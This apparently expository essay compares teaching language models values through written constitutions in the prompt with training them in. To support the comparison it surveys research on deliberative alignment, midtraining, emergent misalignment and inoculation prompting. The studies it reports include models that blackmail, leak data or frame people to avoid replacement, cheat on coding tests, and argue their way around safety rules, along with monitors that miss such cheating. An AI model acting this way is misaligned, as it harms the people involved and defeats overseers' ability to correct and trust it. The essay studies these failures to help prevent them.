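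Some rules need enforcement outside the agent. For example, a project that requires human approval can configure its repository to reject any change that a person hasn't approved. Yang and colleagues recommend this for bans and handovers, because even telling an agent directly which rule it had broken rarely got it to stop.

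## A constitution in the prompt and a constitution in training

A rules file applies to one project, but the companies that build language models write documents about how their models should behave everywhere. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its document a Model Spec. A developer could put either one in the prompt, like AGENTS.md. Both companies also turn such documents into training data, so that a model behaves as the document describes even when the text is not in the prompt.

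### What the two documents ask of a model

In its constitution, Anthropic asks the model to be honest, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and support human oversight. It also describes the character it wants the model to have, including a stable sense of identity, and sets some hard constraints. OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, quote its principles that the model should assume best intentions, take an objective point of view and have no agenda of its own. Other parts restrict dangerous content and regulated advice, such as financial advice.

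Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, attribute some of the difference to two views about what generalises. Suppose a company's email agent learns that it will be shut down and finds material it could use for blackmail. A rule can forbid blackmail, and further rules can forbid leaks and sabotage. An explanation of why an AI system should accept a legitimate shutdown might cover all three, along with actions nobody thought to list, but it might also be too vague to stop a model that has a strong reason to act.

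### Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises the answer using a written principle and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and these choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

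OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) criticises this approach because the principles only help to label the training data. The model has to infer the rules from the labels, without ever learning the text. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models, teaches the text itself:

1. Developers start with a reasoning model that they have trained to be helpful, without any safety data.
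2. They put the relevant parts of the safety specification in the system prompt. The model then answers requests, and its reasoning refers to the specification.
3. A reward model that can read the specification filters the answers.
4. The developers delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, including the reasoning. To reproduce the answers, the model now has to recall the policy.
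5. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores new answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website and disguises the request with a letter-substitution cipher. The model, o1, decodes the request, recalls the policy against facilitating wrongdoing and refuses. PurpCode later adapted this method to secure coding.

According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), deliberative alignment grew out of the observation that stronger reasoning models already respond more safely when the policies are in the prompt. But comprehensive policies take up a lot of context.

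OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting attempts to evade its safety rules, and that it also refused fewer harmless requests. Those models differ from o1 in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the text.

Long rule lists may work less well for weaker models. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) examines open models that lack advanced reasoning. Referring these models to extensive safety codes did not consistently make them harmless, and it made them less helpful. Training them on simple codes with example cases worked more reliably. In PRECEPT's results on code, general principles similarly had little effect until the text described where and how they applied.

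### Teaching the document before the behaviour

Demonstrations of good behaviour don't show why the behaviour is good. Li and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model on conversations in which it prefers cream cheese to Brie. The model could learn to value affordable things, to value American things, or just to like certain cheeses.

Model spec midtraining adds a stage between pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general text, and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on AI-written documents that discuss the content of the specification. Fine-tuning on examples then teaches the model to act on the specification.

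For the cheese experiment, Li and colleagues wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences. One explained the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. For each specification, they midtrained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about it, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Midtraining without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect.

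Li and colleagues then tested a more serious behaviour, agentic misalignment. The model manages a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations, very different from an agent's work with tools.

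| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning, based on deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Model spec midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The table shows that documents about the specification added something that demonstrations had not taught. It does not show that midtraining beats OpenAI's full deliberative alignment method, because the middle row copies only that method's fine-tuning stage. The specification also directly discussed self-preservation, which the test measures, so a constitution that never mentioned it might help less.

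More demonstrations can partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With midtraining, models needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to get comparable results. On Qwen3, however, fine-tuning with reasoning caught up at the largest amounts of data, where both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. It would take a harder test to tell whether midtraining still helps a model that has already had extensive training in reasoning.

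### Rules, subrules and reasons

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the document, all with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another divided each rule into many subrules, and the third explained the reasons for each rule at about the same length as the subrules. The researchers used each version for midtraining and fine-tuning, with equal amounts of data.

Both longer versions reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify causing harm:

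| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is good evidence for including reasons, because the version with subrules was just as long but didn't help as much.

A later experiment found almost no benefit from including reasons in a constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The resulting models differed little on tests of misalignment, honesty and capability, both before and after further training that rewarded rule-breaking.

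The quality of the reasons may explain the conflict. Li and colleagues explained what could go wrong if the model acted on fear or trusted its own judgement too far. In the constitution based on loyalty to America, the reason to avoid harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That reason does little to help a model decide what counts as harm. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

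### How Anthropic teaches Claude the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded when Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests of agentic misalignment. Anthropic first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant did nothing wrong. The rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

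They then generated better transcripts by adding instructions to the system prompt, which they removed before training. The most effective set told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be open about its uncertainty, and to argue against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. The assistant avoided the harmful action in both the old and new transcripts, but in the new ones it more often explained its ethical reasoning. Training on the new transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

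A dataset less similar to the tests worked even better for its size. In it, the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement as a set of test-like transcripts 28 times larger. The most important step in creating them was to show Claude the relevant section of the constitution and have it rewrite the assistant's response. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

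In these experiments, written principles in the prompt first improve the model's answers, and training then makes such answers more likely when the principles are absent. Faults in the principles, or in the model's interpretation of them, would therefore carry over to the trained model.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, the two together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. However, they gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so the training had not fully made them answer as Claude.

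The improvement from the documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. But that training pushed in the same direction as the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### When later training or pressure works against the constitution

A small amount of contrary data can undo midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the model assigns trading ships' crews to jobs in an invented world. A charter ranks the crews by criteria such as how few jobs they have had that year, and never mentions price. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about this charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest.

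When the charter's choice later differed from the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. In conversation, the model trained on those examples still described the charter and claimed to prefer rules over profit about as much as before. Asking a model about its constitution may therefore reveal little about whether the model will follow it, just as a model can explain a security principle while writing code that violates it.

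Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses 53% of the time after midtraining on the charter, compared with 19% after midtraining on unrelated text. Midtraining on the charter helped, but far less than demonstrations did. The model followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without midtraining on the charter.

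In another experiment, closer to coding agents, they midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of the language with conventions such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations of four of its rules but not four others. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the undemonstrated rules less often, even though the documents had described them. A company that wanted to teach secure coding through documents would probably also have to demonstrate each important practice.

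Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones that Baines and colleagues used.

Baines and colleagues cite a study in which midtraining a 120-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's own constitution helped in several settings, but had weaker effects when the model had to resist pressure or handle conflict. The midtrained versions blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a control, and this advantage remained after ordinary fine-tuning and further training on unrelated maths problems. They also did better at first when a user pressed them over two turns or when two values conflicted, but these advantages disappeared after fine-tuning. The study did not test whether teaching the model the same content during fine-tuning would have worked as well.

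Khursheed and colleagues found that training a model on a constitution slowed a more direct attack on its values but didn't prevent the change. They taught their constitutions to gpt-oss-20b, then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers when a request looked like a maths problem. Halfway through the reinforcement learning, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. By the end, the rates were about equal.

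The constitution did affect how the models reasoned. The models that had learned a constitution preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers. Reminding the trained models of the constitution, either in the prompt or at the start of their reasoning, did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level. A written reminder therefore can't be relied on to repair a model whose later training rewarded it for breaking the same rule.

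Some of the teaching survived in behaviour that the reward did not target. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks. The models with a constitution learned to cheat on those tasks, but on short writing tasks they still cheated about half as often as the original model.

A constitution may have more influence if it is introduced earlier in training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections based on a constitution into about a tenth of a model's pretraining documents. Models that saw the reflections from the start followed the constitution better than models that saw them only at the end. They also chose the harmful option less often in moral dilemmas unlike any in their training. The difference on these dilemmas grew from about 4 to 19 percentage points when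 the researchers went from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text. However, adding the reflections only at the end was enough for resistance to jailbreaks. Even the larger model is very small by current standards, and only a company that trains a model from scratch could use this method.

### Reversing a clause in the prompt

A constitution in the prompt requires no retraining, but it can conflict with preferences the model learned in training. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) tested this with pairs of opposite system prompts. One told the model to protect people from harm even if the answer became less complete, and the other told it to give the fully useful answer even at some risk. The user's request stayed the same, such as how to knock down a wasp nest above the front door that night.

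The researchers tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The clause appeared alone in some runs and as part of a longer constitution in others. Another language model scored how well each response preserved the two competing values. A response counted as breaking the clause if it favoured the value that the clause ranked lower.

Che and Wu report how predictable these violations were, not how often they happened. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen compliant response. Guessing gives 0.5. For three pairs of values, a predictor based only on which way the clause pointed scored about 0.7 on the Qwen2.5 models. It would have scored about 0.5 if the models had obeyed both versions equally well, so the models must have broken one version more often than the other.

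On some other pairs, such as honesty against a person's long-term wellbeing, every model scored above 0.875. A score that high implies that the responses mostly favoured the same value whichever one the clause prioritised, so the prompt text alone evidently did not settle these conflicts.

Che and Wu also predicted violations of the three original pairs from the models' internal activations, with scores of 0.79 to 0.88. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. So a model's default leaning seems to affect the outcome while the model is still processing the instruction. All five models are small and fairly old, and a current frontier model may follow a reversed clause much more reliably.

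Reinforcement learning that rewards contrary behaviour can also weaken a model's adherence to a constitution in its prompt.

Asking the model to check its answer against the constitution may help. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method in which a model answers, reasons about whether the answer fits the constitution, and revises it. Models consistently followed the constitution better with this method than when they were only given the constitution before answering, even if they had no training on it. The extra reasoning takes time, though less when the first answer already complies. Coding agents showed a similar improvement when a check exposed a broken rule and they went back to fix it.

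### Conflicts that the document leaves open

Even a perfectly obedient model needs to know which principle takes priority when two conflict. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values and gave them to 12 models. The models' responses diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of these requests.

The researchers then tested five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, received the complete Model Spec and decided whether each response complied. By majority vote, the judges found that all five models failed to comply on 1.1% of a random sample of requests. This rose to 5.1% on requests where the five models disagreed strongly with one another. Some of these failures came from contradictions in the document. When a request might serve legitimate research but could also be dangerous,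 refusing conflicts with the instruction to assume best intentions, and answering conflicts with the safety rules.

The judges also applied the same text differently. Any two of them agreed on 68 to 77% of responses. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. The judge o3 rated the response compliant because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it non-compliant because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. The Model Spec is unclear on whether an omission can break its rule on accuracy.

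Zhang and colleagues chose requests that would produce conflicts, so these failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But the judges' disagreement matters for both ways of using a constitution. A model with the text in its prompt has to interpret it, and deliberative alignment relies on a reward model that interprets it during training. If the reward model interprets a vague clause one way, the trained model will habitually follow that interpretation, and users will not see that the document also allowed another.

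### The missing direct comparison

The cleanest test would give one copy of a model a constitution in its prompt, train another copy on the same constitution, and compare them on the same tasks. No one seems to have published figures from such a test. Li and colleagues compared kinds of training, and Che and Wu compared versions of a prompt. Khursheed and colleagues combined training and prompting, but that experiment began with a model that further training had already corrupted.

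The closest comparison from coding is PurpCode. Its training led to far more secure code, according to a static analyzer, than a general policy in the prompt alone. But the rules used in training were more specific than the policy, so the two models did not receive the same text.

*Reflect* could support a fairer comparison because its revised answers can also serve as training data. One copy of a model could revise its answers with the constitution in its prompt, and a second copy could be trained on those revisions and answer without the constitution. A fair test would have to count the extra computation the first copy uses on every answer.

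Deliberative alignment gives some reason to expect the trained copy to do better on familiar requests. Its training examples come from a model with the specification in its prompt, and the developers keep only the answers that pass a filter. Training on these filtered answers could make a model more consistent than the prompted model that wrote them. The results from Baines and colleagues suggest that this advantage could be small or absent for a clause that the examples never demonstrated. The prompted copy would at least have that clause in its prompt, and its developers could rewrite the clause without retraining the model.

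## How far secure coding can stand for values

An attack on a download page either works or fails, while honesty and restraint are much harder to test. It is therefore tempting to use the results on code to predict how a constitution will work. The inference runs as follows:

1. Models know the principles of secure coding.
2. Supplying those principles as text changes their code unevenly.
3. A constitution is also general text.
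4. So a constitution supplied only as text will change a model's conduct unevenly.

This is an argument from analogy, so even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if values resemble secure coding in whatever makes the text work better in some cases than in others.

### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for common flaws. Models did well on Patir and colleagues' questions about published security rules. Morkonda and colleagues describe a model that wrote insecure code and added a comment calling it "HIGHLY insecure in a real application". In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, simply asking for secure code substantially improved the results of six commercial models. The request contained no security information, so the models must have had some knowledge they weren't using. The premise is weaker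 for dangers specific to C and C++, and it fails for rules that only a project's developers know.

The second premise is also well supported. Andročec's security paragraph, for example, reduced scanner findings but also led agents to add vulnerable packages. Text can also lead a model to write secure code that fails the task. Patir and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B criticise and rewrite its own code. The model removed a command-injection flaw by replacing the required directory listing with a different one, so the program failed its functional test.

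However, training also changes behaviour unevenly, so the second premise gives no reason to prefer training. Minder and colleagues compared their trained models' priorities among 16 values with those their constitution implied. The models that had seen the constitution from the start of pretraining came closest, but no training recipe matched the implied priorities significantly better than chance.

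The third premise is the weakest. A constitution can explain its reasons and describe particular situations, which a line such as "validate data length" does not. In the guidance ladder, a security principle began to help once it identified the kind of code and the check required. A constitution could be equally specific about kinds of situation. So the premise describes how people often write constitutions, but they could write them differently.

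Some direct evidence from outside secure coding also supports the conclusion. In Unfinished-Bench, agents broke workplace rules far more often when the rules came from an internal document than when they came from the user's request.

### Where the comparison may fail

Insecure code is usually a mistake. A safe download page serves the user just as well as one that leaks files. In a value conflict, by contrast, the rule forbids something that the task or the training rewards. Unfinished-Bench showed that agents often break a rule they have just written down when following it would keep them from finishing the task.

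Training on the rule may not solve this problem either. Khursheed and colleagues used reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded cheating. On tests that a model could pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and models trained on a constitution also learned to cheat. They then spent about a quarter of each training step on questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, but the models cheated just as much on the coding tests. Secure-coding experiments rarely include such a conflict between rule and reward, so they may overstate how reliable written principles and training would be for values.

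Code also has better tests than values do, though the advantage is smaller than it seems. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), 62.0 to 87.3% of working programs failed at least one security test, but static analyzers flagged only 4.2 to 5.6% of those insecure programs. Most of the flaws became visible only because somebody had written the right attack. Once that attack exists, everyone can agree on the result, whereas the judges who applied OpenAI's Model Spec often disagreed about the same response, even with the full text in front of them.

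Another difference might make written principles work better for values than for code. An agent securing the download page has to find the right function and choose a check that stops the attack, whereas it may only have to leave out a false sentence to avoid lying to a customer. Other value judgements do need detail, such as whether leaving evolution out of a science curriculum is a failure of accuracy. Nobody has measured how many value judgements are of each kind.

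These differences push in opposite directions, so results on code cannot predict how large a constitution's effect will be. They do justify treating a model's ability to explain a principle as poor evidence that it will follow it. This was true of both the security principles and the invented shipping charter in the midtraining experiments.

### How insecure code changed a model's conduct

Secure coding and values are also linked in training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that did not mention security. Every answer was only vulnerable code, with no warning. In one example, the code copied a file and gave every user of the computer full access to the copy.

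The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code. When a user said they were bored, it suggested looking for expired medicine that might make them feel woozy. In another answer, it said AI should enslave humans. A judge model rated 20% of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. This spread from a narrow task to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

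Betley and colleagues compared the model with three controls:

- **Secure code:** a model trained on safe answers to the coding requests.
- **Harmful requests:** a model trained to stop refusing them.
- **Teaching:** a model trained on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it explicitly, for instance to teach a class.

None of the controls showed similar broad misconduct. The teaching control is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the request had changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. In the original data, the assistant gives users dangerous code without telling them, while in the teaching data it does what the user asked.

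The effect is real but less general than the first figures suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original researchers picked the eight questions because they produced interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, training each twice. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

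They also found that the misconduct usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early could avoid it while keeping at least 90% of the trained coding behaviour. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a smaller model that early stopping would not be a simple remedy, so whether it works may depend on the model.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model adopts a malicious persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue instead in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the misconduct spreads to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this similarity predicted how harmful the answers became, with an average rank correlation of 0.73. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The scores are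 rough, since the judge model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect sensitive to superficial features. Differences in length between the good and bad answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once.

The teaching control also looks less reliable than it first did. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching data. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 7.1% were misaligned when the questions came in a prompt about preparing materials for a class, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation. Under 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, so a developer who tested only ordinary conversation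 would have missed that the rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

None of this shows that teaching a model to write secure code gives it better values. The model trained on secure code behaved well, but the original model had too, which left no room for improvement. Schreiber and Goldstein note that even fine-tuning on secure code can slightly weaken alignment.

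### Inoculation prompting

The teaching control suggests that the instruction accompanying an answer affects what a model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, developers use this effect deliberately by adding an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. They then remove the instruction when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on maths answers written in Spanish and capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

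They propose that the instruction makes the training data less surprising. For a request x and a training answer y, ordinary fine-tuning minimises

−log p(y | x).

With an added instruction c, it minimises

−log p(y | c, x).

Suppose that before training, the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 50% with it. The loss starts at 4.6 without the instruction and 0.7 with it, so training with the instruction is less likely to make the model answer in Spanish generally.

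The method also worked on insecure code. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts, the model still learned to write insecure code but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. An instruction describing the model's code as often containing subtle errors also worked, but one worded much like it that didn't mention errors did not, so the instruction's meaning mattered. Tan and colleagues think the teaching requests in the earlier experiment worked the same way.

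Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, compared an instruction given during training with one given only afterwards. They trained a small model, Qwen 2, on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. Some training prompts, called inoculation prompts, asked for such programs. Models trained with any of the four inoculation prompts later wrote correct solutions more often than a model trained without one and told only at test time to write a general solution. Two of the four prompts left the model better than it had been before training, although every training example hard-coded the answer.

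The wording of the training instruction can matter a great deal. In a test of whether models agree with a user's wrong answer, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to produce the unwanted behaviour when asked.

Inoculation makes an unwanted behaviour less common by default but does not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. But they often did when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found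 that a prompt was more likely to bring the behaviour back if it put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity in wording predicted this less well.

Newer versions reduce this problem but don't solve it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), a variant called stratified inoculation prompting let through less of the unwanted trait than the ordinary method did in all 36 comparisons, 33 of them clearly. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea earlier in training, but including the word "quarantine" in the prompt still raised measured misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51.

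### Text and training depend on each other

These experiments make it hard to separate giving a model text from training it, because training on the same answers can produce different behaviour depending on the instruction that accompanied them. A developer who writes a constitution therefore also has to consider the prompts in every other training task. If a prompt forbids cheating but the reward favours it, the model may learn that it can ignore such rules. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models.

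The effect of a prompt also depends on earlier training. None of the inoculation prompts made the original Qwen 2 model cheat, probably because nobody had yet trained it to follow instructions. The Hitler experiment shows that training can give a sentence an effect its author would not guess from its meaning. So even a constitution supplied only as text relies on training to make the model read it as intended.

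The two routes still differ in what people can do with them.

### What each route offers those who set the rules

| | Text supplied with the task | Values trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People can read the rule, but must test whether the model follows it | People must infer the rule from behaviour or internal activations |
| Speed of revision | Minutes to edit, plus testing | New training, testing and release |
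| Use across models | Easy to copy, with varying effects | Each model needs training, though the data may be reusable |
| Persistence | Requires the text in context, and compliance may fade | Works without the text, but later training can weaken it |
| Who can change it | Whoever controls the prompt or file | The model's maker, and anyone able to fine-tune the model |

A written rule is valuable even when compliance is uncertain, because people can read it and object before it causes harm. Trained values are harder to examine. Che and Wu could partly predict from a model's activations which of two values it would favour. They also shifted the balance in the intended direction on all eight pairs they tried, but only in a small model. A model's written reasoning can reveal when it is arguing its way around a rule. But after Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating, monitors on one of the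 coding benchmarks caught a smaller share of cheating by the constitution-trained models than by the original model.

Some trained values can also last longer than others. Khursheed and colleagues used constitutions to teach models to prefer American companies and certain cheeses. The cheese preference mostly survived further training, but the preference for American companies often weakened, even when that training still rewarded following the constitution.

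A team can correct a written rule quickly, but an attacker who can edit the same file can change it too. Fewer people can change a model's weights, but a customer who fine-tunes a model for one task could accidentally change its behavior on others. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate, they removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A customer would have to know about the danger to take this precaution.

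### The case for text, for training and for both

The best reason to rely on written principles is that they let people other than the model's maker help shape its behavior. A hospital or a software project can write down what it requires, see exactly what the model received, and withdraw a mistaken rule the same day. Editing text also avoids the side effects of changing the weights, which can reach far beyond the intended task, as emergent misalignment shows. The case for text is strongest for local rules, rules that change often, and rules whose violations an outside check can catch.

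Training is better suited to values that must hold even when nobody states them in the prompt. The person writing the prompt may be careless or hostile, and a user who needs protection may not know what to ask for. A constitution supplied only as text gives no protection if someone leaves it out. Experiments by Wichers and colleagues also show that adding a safety instruction after training can do little to correct what a model learned from bad examples. Work on model spec midtraining suggests that a model can learn the reasons behind rules through training and apply those reasons in situations the examples never covered.

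If both are used, training would supply the general values and the habit of following legitimate instructions, while text would supply local detail and corrections needed before the next model. A little evidence suggests that their effects can add up. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model to score restaurant reviews, inoculation reduced its reliance on a misleading cue, and an instruction at test time usually reduced it slightly further. Text seems to work better when it supplements training that supports the same values than when it is used to repair training that worked against them, since reminders did not restore the earlier conduct of Khursheed and colleagues' models.
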